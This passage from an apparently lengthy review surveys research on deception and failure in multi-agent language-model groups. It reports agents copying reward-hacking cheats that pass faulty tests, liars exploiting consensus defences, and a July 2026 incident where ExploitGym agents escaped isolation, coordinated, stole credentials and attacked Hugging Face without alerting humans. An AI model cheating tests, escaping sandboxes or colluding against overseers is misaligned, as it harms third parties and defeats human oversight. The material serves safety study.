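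The table shows how games among GPT-4o agents ended. Each figure is a range because it depends on how large a majority counts as consensus and how much support makes a rival camp:

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0–52.6% | 26.3–34.2% | 13.2–23.7% |
| 16 | 50.0–52.6% | 0.0–10.5% | 18.4–44.7% |
| 64 | 36.8–42.1% | 0.0–5.3% | 34.2–55.3% |
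| 128 | 37.8–40.5% | 0.0% | 56.8–59.5% |

Small groups often converged on one false belief, whereas large groups split between the truth and a plausible but false alternative. The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16.

The researchers attribute the shift to which agents see which pieces. Some pieces firmly convince an agent of the right country, some convince it of a wrong one, and the rest leave it open to persuasion. Agents with decisive pieces behave like zealots, although they follow the rules in good faith. In one version of the model, about 29% of agents are firmly committed to the right country and 16% to a wrong one.

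If so, a quarter of groups of 4 have no member who is firmly right, so a false belief can take over unopposed. Almost every group of 16 has at least one such member, but 94% also have at least one who is firmly wrong. These members cannot convert each other, so both beliefs persist in a large group. The model reproduces the peak in accuracy only after averaging over games with different shares of misleading pieces.

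A split leaves some agents with the right answer, and Pavlova and Tanaka argue that it can be less dangerous than collapse. They did not test deceptive agents. A deceptive agent could act like one that holds firmly to a wrong answer, and in a small group there might be no other agent to contradict it.

A well-informed agent's influence also depended on its place in the order of meetings. In a game with eight agents, the researchers gave one agent at a time a piece that clearly came from the German flag. Giving it to one particular agent, whose messages reached the rest sooner, raised the share of correct agents from 25% to 100%. Giving it to some others, whose original pieces were equally uninformative, raised the share only to about 38%. A liar in the best position would presumably have the same advantage, but each figure comes from a single game.

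Instructions about how much to trust peers had a large effect on accuracy. When all agents could see everyone's current answer, accuracy rose from 54% to 81% as they were instructed to give their peers more weight. When agents met in pairs, accuracy peaked at an intermediate level of trust and then fell because agents relied too much on mistaken partners.

Mixed groups of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 agents did better than groups of either model alone. The two models had similar accuracy by themselves but made different errors. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 made more guesses that did not. GPT-5.4 was better at using other agents' messages to think of more countries that fit.

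Some models also kept to good evidence better than others. In one test, an agent saw a piece of evidence that fitted only one country, along with up to eight earlier messages naming another. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the evidence, but Claude Haiku 4.5 named the wrong country more often as the false messages accumulated.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

Agents can also mislead one another without exchanging arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people in which visitors to a website could see how often others had downloaded each song. They used 13 language models and 168,480 agents.

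One at a time, agents saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one version, they saw no information about earlier choices. In a second, they saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in a third, the most recommended songs also came first in the list. For each model, the researchers ran each of the two versions with visible counts eight times, with 720 agents per run and all counts starting at zero.

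Every model's recommendations shifted away from its independent choices when counts were visible. The researchers measured this shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations when counts are visible and $q_i$ is its share when they are hidden. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted by popularity.

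Different songs won in different runs of the same model. With the ordered list, the choices of the first 30 agents, about 4% of those in a run, predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for all 13 models. A few attackers that arrived early might therefore choose the winner, though Hashemi and colleagues did not test this.

People made similar mistakes but tended to recover. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. The language-model groups showed no consistent improvement. In both kinds of group, a song kept every recommendation it received, whereas a honeybee site loses support unless new scouts keep approving it. This might be one reason the models did not consistently improve, but it cannot explain the difference between people and models.

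The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to the songs, could sample as many as they liked and chose which to download. More capable models herded less, as did models designed to reason before they answer. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding. An agent that examines more options itself has a chance to notice that the popular one is poor, much like an ant that follows a guide to a nest and inspects it before recruiting others.

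### A colleague's accepted cheat

In the experiments on songs and flags, agents adopted one another's opinions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents also adopt one another's misconduct. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report a problem if they could not finish.

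Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their colleagues' code, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The teams produced these cheats themselves, so other differences between teams could have contributed. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The starting rate of 44% was high largely because the instructions stated that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

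An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and suggests that the group tolerates it. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record labelled it as rejected, which suggests that approval encourages copying. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But many agents still copied rejected cheats, so seeing the method must also encourage copying. In one test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record used it.

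An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked best before the cheat had official approval. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record carried no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted. A warning in the shared record had almost no effect.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheat, without any labels, in networks of 256 agents. Another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of the free agents cheated in the round after the cheat appeared, and 30% did so three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept this to 12%. On a second problem, none of the free agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

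This kind of spread undermines an assumption of fault bounds, that the designer can limit how many members are corrupted. One planted cheat led about 57 others to break the rules, which left 23% of the group corrupted. A system that could tolerate 10% would have seemed safe at the start, but the corruption would have exceeded its limit.

Goals can spread in the same way. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that one agent receives in its instructions and then persuades others to adopt through ordinary messages. Some agents also wrote the idea into files, where it remained after they lost their memory of the conversation. The ideas did not spread to agents that were explicitly warned about them.

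### Why wrong agreement is rare in some experiments and common in others

Liars mostly prevented agreement in the number games, while a committed minority could convert everyone in the letter game. These results are compatible because the attackers had different goals, and the liars in both number games had instructions to stop the honest agents from agreeing. Berdoz and colleagues note that they tested only one strategy. If all the liars had promoted the same number, as a committed minority would, wrong agreement might have been much more common, especially since the honest agents had instructions to follow what most others proposed.

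A group's robustness also depends on its rule for ending a decision. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the whole group protects against premature agreement but lets a few members delay the decision. In the letter and song experiments, the groups never closed the question with a vote, so pressure could continue until they gave way.

Agents resist false claims better when they can check them. They noticed syntax errors in code, and most models stuck with a flag piece that matched only one country. They had no comparable way to check a letter or a political opinion, and few agents read the lyrics of any given song. But a check helps only if it is sound. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic test was wrong, and its approval made cheating spread faster.

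How messages travel affects groups differently. Seeing every answer at once helped in the Flag Game, where the errors were honest and the agents had different evidence, but Dao found group chat dangerous when some members were malicious. Agents who see more of each other's messages get more evidence, but a liar's messages also reach more agents.

Most of the evidence on deliberate saboteurs comes from old or small models. GPT-3.5 was released in 2022, Llama 2 in 2023, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 in 2024, and Qwen3 in 2025. Newer models may do better, since the larger Qwen3 model agreed more often and more capable models were less prone to herding. They may also lie more skilfully, as GPT-4o did when it played the saboteur.

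Vaid's results show that newer models are not necessarily harder to corrupt. One accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58% and had a larger effect on gpt-4.1, but gpt-5.6-luna ended up cheating more than either. Training by a particular company also does not seem to determine how susceptible a model is. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied other agents' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas Vaid's own tests showed the reverse pattern.

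## Tests of defences for language-model collectives

Fault-tolerant protocols count matching messages, but honest language-model agents seldom produce them. Two agents may describe the same solution in different words, or read the same evidence and disagree about what it shows. Berdoz and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how the classical guarantees carry over to agents whose output is partly random. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that classical protocols have limited use in groups of such agents because the protocols cannot process the meaning of responses.

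The theorems still hold because their proofs treat a proposal as a string of symbols and don't depend on its meaning. A hundred agents, up to 33 of them corrupted, can run the procedure of Lamport and colleagues on whole paragraphs, because each agent only has to copy a paragraph exactly and pass it on, which ordinary software can do. All the honest agents then hold the same hundred paragraphs. The one-third limit also still applies. A traitor among three generals can prevent reliable agreement by imitating what a loyal general would send in a different situation, and it can do that in prose as easily as in one-word orders.

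The difficult part is choosing an answer after the agents have agreed on the list. Strong validity protects a proposal that all the honest members share, but no such proposal exists if no two paragraphs are identical. To vote, the agents must also decide which paragraphs count as the same answer. If each agent asks its own language model, honest agents may group the same list differently and reach different decisions. The group needs a definition of "same answer" that gives every honest member the same result.

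### Comparing verdicts and comparing reasons

The simplest way to define agreement is to have agents answer in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a short list. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol that uses a fixed format for the verdict and also tries to compare the agents' reasons. Ten agents, of which up to $f=2$ are corrupted, judge whether some evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A verdict passes only if $2f+1=5$ agents sign it. The protocol then checks whether at least five of the verdict's supporters gave similar reasons.

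The protocol measures similarity with a sentence encoder, a small model that turns texts into vectors, with similar meanings giving vectors that point in similar directions. It accepts reasons within about 37 degrees of a central one. Xu and Ounis attacked it with agents that voted with the honest majority but gave corrupted reasons. The honest reasons varied so much that a tenth of them lay more than 57 degrees from their centre. The corrupted reasons typically lay 33 to 49 degrees from that centre, and 90% of the more evasive ones passed.

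A simple comparison of wording caught between 38% and 80% of the attacks, while the encoder caught at most 8%, with both methods set to reject 5% of honest reasons. The wording comparison also gives exactly the same result on every machine, which an encoder may not.

Tightening the output format cut the spread of the honest reasons by a factor of about twenty and left the attacks as far from them as before, which made filtering possible. This helps only with tasks that allow such short answers. For those tasks, the agents could often choose from fixed options instead, which software could compare directly.

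Checking agents' reasons as well as their votes did not make the verdicts safer. Xu and Ounis prove that if the number of agents giving similar reasons is large enough to guarantee the verdict, the vote count already guarantees it. In their tests, the full protocol and a signed majority vote reached decisions on the same tasks.

The protocol's designers also found an attack on it. On one claim about the climate, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Both corrupted agents voted "support", which gave each side the five votes it needed. The published rule for breaking ties put "support" first, so the protocol certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

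Xu and Ounis now require a lead of at least one vote, which left 2% of tasks undecided. This rule stops this attack but not every attack. If four honest agents vote "insufficient", three "support" and one "refute", two liars can still make "support" win five to four. The lead must be larger than $f$ to guarantee that the honest agents' most common verdict wins, because up to $f$ of the winning votes may come from liars.

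In the running example, ten liars helped B win by 52 votes to 48. A rule requiring a lead of more than ten votes would have left the group without a decision.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng and colleagues change how the votes count. Their method is called CP-WBFT, for Confidence Probe-based Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance, and it gives more weight to agents that are more confident. It works as follows:

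1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a simple classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations, after training on examples of right and wrong answers.
2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

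The researchers tested seven agents, six of them "Byzantine", on ten questions about mathematics and ten about safe behaviour. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer every time in every network layout. They present this as success at a fault rate of 85.7%, far above the classical limit.

However, the six agents ran on a weaker model than the honest agent and otherwise followed the rules, so they were not lying. The researchers picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. In the test with the classifier, only the honest agent was right at the start. When all the agents could hear one another, the other six switched to the correct answer, which a saboteur would not do.

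In the version with stated confidence, many of the "malicious" agents gave correct first answers. When all the agents were linked, 49 of the 70 first answers to the mathematics questions (70%) were correct. The one honest agent gave at most 10 of these, so the other six were right at least 65% of the time. On the safety questions, the same version chose correctly in only 20% to 40% of cases.

The agents also disagreed despite the group's perfect score with the classifier. When they formed a chain, only three of the seven ended with the right answer on average, but the test counted every round as a success because the most confident answer was correct. Ten successes in ten questions are also compatible with a true success rate of about 69%.

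A liar can claim to be certain, and because the method compares average confidence, a large honest majority offers no protection. If 99 agents support A with a confidence of 0.95 and one liar supports B with a confidence of 1, B wins. The method's fault bound is then zero. Confidence measured by the classifier is harder to fake than a stated score, but someone has to run the classifier on the liar's own model and report the result honestly, which a group without a trusted operator cannot ensure.

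Agents under CP-WBFT adopt a neighbour's answer based only on its confidence, like honeybee recruits that copy an exaggerated dance without visiting the site.

### Letting each receiver judge

Lee and colleagues respond to this objection by having each agent judge the answers it receives. They call their method Self-Anchored Consensus. An agent first solves the problem and scores its own solution between 0 and 1. In every round after that, it does the following:

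- It collects its neighbours' answers and scores them with its own language model, ignoring any confidence they claim.
- Of the answers it scored below its own, it discards the $F$ lowest, or all of them if there are no more than $F$.
- It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.
- It scores its new answer.

The filter adapts W-MSR, but it discards only low scores, whereas W-MSR discards extreme values at both ends.

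The designer chooses $F$ so that no reliable agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours. Every answer a reliable agent keeps therefore scores at least as well as some reliable agent's answer, by the same counting argument as for W-MSR. Lee and colleagues also require the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, so that every agent has a neighbour left after filtering and the network does not break into isolated parts.

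This is a weaker guarantee than the one for W-MSR. It concerns the scores an agent gives, and a convincing lie may score higher than the truth. It also doesn't ensure that the honest agents reach the same answer. W-MSR does, but it needs a $(2F+1)$-robust network. With $F=3$, as in these experiments, the network would have to be 7-robust, and a network of seven agents can be at most 4-robust.

The experiments compared the method with CP-WBFT, using liars that gave a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1. Most tests had four honest agents on a strong model, two on a weaker one, and one liar. The last row of the table is for four strong agents and three liars. The figures are the average accuracy of the strong agents, and the ranges cover different network layouts:

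| Test and strong model | Before talking | After CP-WBFT | After Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 77–81% | 41–50% | 77–80% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17–39% | 78–82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0–18% | 67–70% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

A single false claim of certainty was enough to make CP-WBFT fail. Self-Anchored Consensus preserved most of the strong agents' accuracy and often improved that of the weaker ones. In a test with smaller open models on 500 mathematics problems, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from about 43% to 55–60% and the strong agents' from 68% to 71–72%.

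The strong agents often gained nothing from the exchange, though. In the HMMT test, all four were right on every problem before they talked, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds, the majority was right on 93.3% of problems. The method also needs 91 calls to a language model for seven agents over six rounds, compared with seven calls for a vote on first answers.

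Self-Anchored Consensus ignores agents' claims of confidence, so the liars' false confidence could not affect it. A better test would use wrong answers written to convince the agents that judge them. An answer could also contain an instruction aimed at the judge, which must read a message to score it. Chu warns that malicious intent can spread from one compromised agent through the trust between peers. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attacker, in groups of seven or nine. They also point out that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong.

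### Combining many judges' scores

DecentLLMs, a system that Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes, separates the agents that answer from those that judge. It has no leader, because leaders that are corrupted can delay a decision and a leader's mediocre proposal may win although someone else has a better one. The process has four steps:

1. Worker agents answer the question without consulting one another. They send their answers by a broadcast procedure that gives every honest evaluator the same text.
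2. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores by the same procedure. For each answer, they compute the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of five scores.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

The evaluators only need an identical list of scores, to which they all apply the same formula, so the system never has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Jo assumes digital signatures, a known maximum delay and an honest majority in each group. Those assumptions let the system tolerate the corruption of more than a third of the members, as they did for the robots with a shared blockchain.

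On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. The size of the advantage depends on how Jo simulated the two alternatives. With nine workers, for example, the simulated leader always proposed the fourth-best answer in the two-thirds vote and the fifth-best in the majority vote, whereas a real leader would sometimes propose the best one.

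Jo tested lying evaluators on a single question. The liars gave full marks to a corrupted worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were up to six liars, but it chose a corrupted one when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority.

The geometric median may be part of the problem. In Jo's example, the honest evaluators gave the winning answer total scores of 66 to 100 and the corrupted answer 0 to 39. With seven liars added, the ordinary median of the totals would be 66 for the winning answer and 39 for the corrupted one, so a correct answer would still win. A geometric median of five separate scores can perform worse because the liars all report the same five scores, while the honest evaluators' scores are spread in different directions.

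Honest judges disagreed widely, giving one correct answer totals from 19 to 100. Jo notes that such disagreement makes the system easier to attack. The honest judges also ranked an incorrect answer fourth out of ten overall. The corrupted answer in this test was easy to recognize because it contained advertisements and altered numbers.

### When only some members have to act

Mao and colleagues avoid the one-third limit by changing the task. Their Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem requires only that either at least $k$ honest agents attack their prey together or none do, and that the group act when every honest agent has seen the prey.

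The protocol runs for a random number of rounds, and a shared source of randomness reveals which round is the last only when that round arrives. With up to $t$ liars, an agent remains willing to attack only while it hears at least $k+t$ agents say yes. In the last round, a willing agent attacks if it hears at least $k$ agents say yes.

Suppose an attack takes three hunters, and a group has three honest hunters who are willing and one liar. The liar says yes to only two of the honest hunters. Those two count four yeses, including their own, and stay willing, while the third counts three and gives up. If this happens just before the final decision, the liar can say yes to both remaining hunters, who each count three yeses and attack without enough support. If there is another round first, neither can count four yeses, so both give up safely.

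The liar therefore has to guess which round is the last. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, the attack works at most 1% of the time.

This protocol can tolerate a large share of liars when $k$ is small. If at least $k+t$ agents are honest, they can start without the liars' help. For example, if two hunters are enough ($k=2$), twelve honest agents can tolerate ten liars ($t=10$), or 45% of the group. Byzantine agreement with ten liars needs 31 members. The protocol needs fewer because it allows honest agents to do different things, so it would not suit a hundred agents that must all install the same patch.

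Mao and colleagues tested the protocol in games played by agents trained with reinforcement learning. It was between 96% and 100% robust in seven of eight settings, and 51.5% robust in the eighth, a small StarCraft battle. They suggest that AI agents could follow the protocol through simple prompt instructions, but these tests did not include language-model agents. The small models in the number games struggled to apply a similar counting rule, so ordinary software should probably do the counting.

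### How a group can do well with more than a third corrupted

The one-third theorem concerns members that cannot check a proposal for themselves. A lieutenant, for example, can learn what the commander ordered only through messages. But if every honest agent can solve a mathematics problem alone, they can all reach the same answer by ignoring every message, even with 99 liars in the group.

These defences are therefore best compared with what the honest agents achieve without communicating. Self-Anchored Consensus is valuable where it improves weak agents' results, but its 93% in the HMMT test is below that baseline. CP-WBFT seemed to raise six weak agents to a perfect score, but only while every agent reported its confidence honestly.

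The theorem also covers every possible attack, including one designed for the protocol. In the experiments, the attackers followed a fixed script or ran on a weaker model, so each test measured a defence's success rate against that attacker. This rate may be a poor guide to how the defence performs against others. For example, CP-WBFT apparently tolerated six faulty agents in seven, but collapsed when one agent overstated its confidence.

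Average accuracy and agreement are also different measures. A group of seven can score 100% when only three members have the right answer, if the scoring rule selects those three. By the theorem's standard, this would be a failure if any of the other four were honest.

Most of these successes would be possible under assumptions that the theorem doesn't make, and none contradicts it. A designer can use the same assumptions if they hold for the task. For example, if a patch has a reliable test, agents can run it and ignore what the others claim. But agents may have nothing to check when they judge which of two plans is wiser, and then the classical limits matter again.

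### Inspection, quorums and exclusion

Self-Anchored Consensus resembles nest choice in ants, where recruits rely on their own appraisal of a site (*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, 2025). An ant examines the nest itself, but a language-model agent scoring an answer may examine only the text, and may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Tools for running code or looking up sources would let agents check answers more directly.

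An insect quorum also depends on members judging separately. When agents debate first, even a unanimous answer may be unreliable. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined 1,963 cases in which honest agents initially disagreed. After three rounds of debate, the agents were unanimously wrong in 469 of these cases (23.9%). Counting the answers agents give before hearing each other would avoid this kind of persuasion.

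In *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?*, Banu (2026) tested a defence modelled on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a signalling chemical and react when enough has built up. Simulated agents reported how suspicious they found the situation. Their reports added to a total that faded over time and triggered an alarm above a threshold. The alarm was active 87% of the time with 8 of 20 agents compromised and never went off when none were, whereas a majority vote detected almost nothing.

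The majority vote could hardly have detected the problem, because only eight of the twenty agents were compromised, too few for a majority. A threshold of six votes would have detected it more than 99% of the time, with almost no false alarms. The compromised agents also revealed themselves by reporting high suspicion, whereas a deceptive agent would report that all was well. The numbers came from random draws, not language models.

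Some defences exclude suspected members. *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, by Darabi, Naik and colleagues, describes one inspired by the immune system. Each agent records safe and dangerous signals from every peer and updates its trust in that peer accordingly. Agents regularly share these trust scores with random peers, average them, and avoid peers with low scores. With GPT-4o, groups using this system scored 88.5 on programming problems, compared with 82.6 for the best of four other designs.

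A lying agent can exploit the averaging of trust scores. If it reports zero trust in an honest agent, and the receiver gives that report the same weight as its own score of 0.9, the receiver's trust in the honest agent falls to 0.45 in one exchange. Discarding extreme scores before averaging would limit this. The design also relies on a central server to update the agents' shared detection model, so it is not fully decentralized.

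### Cross-inhibition has no direct test yet

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of cross-inhibition on language-model agents, with or without corrupted members, or a direct test of an insect-style quorum with deceptive agents. The voting thresholds that language-model groups have used, as in the number game and the climate-claim protocol, came from fault-tolerant computing.

The closest experiment is probably *Waggle*, in which Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow one local rule inspired partly by bees. Every agent runs the same rule and sees only its own information and its neighbours' messages, which carry a level of support, a level of conflict and an expiry time. An agent can commit to an answer, but reports of conflict may lead it to reopen the question. This resembles the stop signal in bees, although the agents respond to evidence and do not target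 supporters of a rival option.

In a task where 64 agents each held part of the information, groups using the trained rule succeeded 58.2% of the time. The next-best method succeeded 43.7% of the time, and a hand-written rule with fading signals succeeded 15.0% of the time. When new evidence contradicted an earlier commitment, agents with the full training recovered in 88.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for agents trained only to imitate good decisions. Recovery fell sharply when the researchers stopped agents from handling conflict or reversing a commitment.

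These results suggest that language-model agents, like bees, benefit from being able to reconsider a decision. But the new evidence in these tests was genuine. A deceptive agent could keep reopening a good decision by reporting false conflicts, and Zou and colleagues warn that malicious messages could spread through local interactions.

*Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) applies insect rules to a different task, using a language model to control simulated ants that search for food. After some adjustments to the prompts, these ants did nearly as well as ants with ordinary programmed rules, and colonies that mixed the two often did better than colonies of either kind alone. So language models can follow insect-style instructions, at least when nobody is trying to mislead them.

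Cross-inhibition might also help a group avoid a bad choice when every option is poor. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* notes that strong enough inhibition can keep a group undecided until a better option appears. It is uncertain whether language-model agents would stay undecided, because an undecided agent may still remember its old answer and the arguments for it.

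## Records of agent collectives in use, and errors shared between models

In an experiment, researchers decide which agents will lie and what they will say. But in July 2026, a large collective of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

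Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board between July 8 and July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The incident partly inspired the Flag Game.

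### A false belief drawn from one paper

The agents on the board wanted to know how OpenAI would score their work. They concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read the record of everything they did and fail any agent that had not solved its task in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such scorer, but the belief shaped most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack began. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a newcomer about ten hours later and warned it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer then organized hundreds of other agents on the assumption that this was true.

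Nobody seems to have lied about the scorer, so these agents were misled members. They could not easily discover the mistake, because scoring began only after an agent had finished and shut down.

Other false theories on the board did not last. The agents' computing environments sometimes restarted, and one agent announced that the restarts came at regular intervals and predicted the next one. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly rejected the theory. An earlier theory that memory shortages caused the restarts lost support as agents reported counterexamples. Agents could observe restarts for themselves, which probably explains why they corrected these errors but not the one about the scorer.

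The number of agents that believed the scorer existed was weak evidence that it did, because they relied on the same paper and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model. Copies of one model may draw the same conclusion from the same text without influencing one another, so similar behaviour on the board doesn't prove that an idea spread between agents. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board on July 9, and about five hours later another apparently had the same idea independently. No agent clearly copied the idea until later.

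### Influence without an appointed leader

Nobody appointed a leader, but some agents had far more influence than others. The newcomer that inherited the notes, an agent the investigators call PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The agent's influence probably came from the notes and from a large computing budget, which let it work for longer than many others.

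This agent was not a main coordinator of the attack, and most agents apparently did not join because of an order. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in learning about the scorer, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. Still, more agents seem to have joined because of the false belief than because of any coordinator.

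After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and a second reproduced the result, hundreds quickly joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Reproducing a result before recruiting others resembles an ant's inspection of a nest, but the agents had tested only whether the method worked, and many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them.

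### Agents that objected

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One took part anyway, reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It treated its peers' behaviour as permission, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat that a colleague had got away with.

A few agents acted on their doubts. One judged the activity malicious and took no part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. One agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed the email was a leading participant in the attack and had supplied stolen credentials for it.

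A veto is useful only if other agents have time to use it. In another case, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did.

An agent that refuses to cooperate or reports the others counts as faulty, because a corrupted member is defined only by the group's own rules, whether or not those rules are good for anyone else. With a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, 700 agents could have agreed on a joint plan despite 233 members that refused, lied or sabotaged it. These agents trusted one another in a project that OpenAI had not sanctioned, so people would have been better off if dissenters had been harder to ignore. A designer could let any member halt a risky action until a human has reviewed it. A corrupted member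 could then cause delays, but this may be acceptable when the action is hard to reverse.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues read the board's messages alongside about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so their account of who wrote what is fairly complete.

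They had much less evidence about causes. They could not run the research model, so they could not test whether the outcome would have changed without the coordinator or the false belief. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and everything after July 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the large amount of material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

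According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training had already left a note in the software store on May 12, asking others to upload a file it could not reach. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels, where further training reinforced it. If so, the agents' readiness to trust one another was a trait they shared through training.

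The agents on the board were also far from a random sample. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. So most agents on the board had the same strong reason to look for a way around the test.

First-hand accounts of false or planted messages passing between deployed agents seem to be rare. The May notes were honest requests, and both they and the July messages came from training and testing, not from products that customers were using. The clearest false message in July was an accident in which one agent confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action. Anyone could post under any name on the board, and *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this weakness as typical. Messages between agents usually carry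 no cryptographic proof of who sent them, and agents often recognize one another by role descriptions that an attacker can imitate.

After the mix-up, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of July 13, at least 19 had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one agent acted on a signature it had not checked.

### Different models, the same mistakes

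A fault bound is useful only if the number of corrupted members stays below it, which is easier to ensure if members fail independently. Knight and Leveson found that versions of a program written by separate teams can fail together, although software engineers had hoped that using separate teams would make failures independent, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts. Running agents on models from different companies is a similar strategy, and recent measurements suggest that it has a similar weakness.

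Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

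A vote is more likely to fail when models choose the same wrong option than when their errors are spread over several. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't select that answer.

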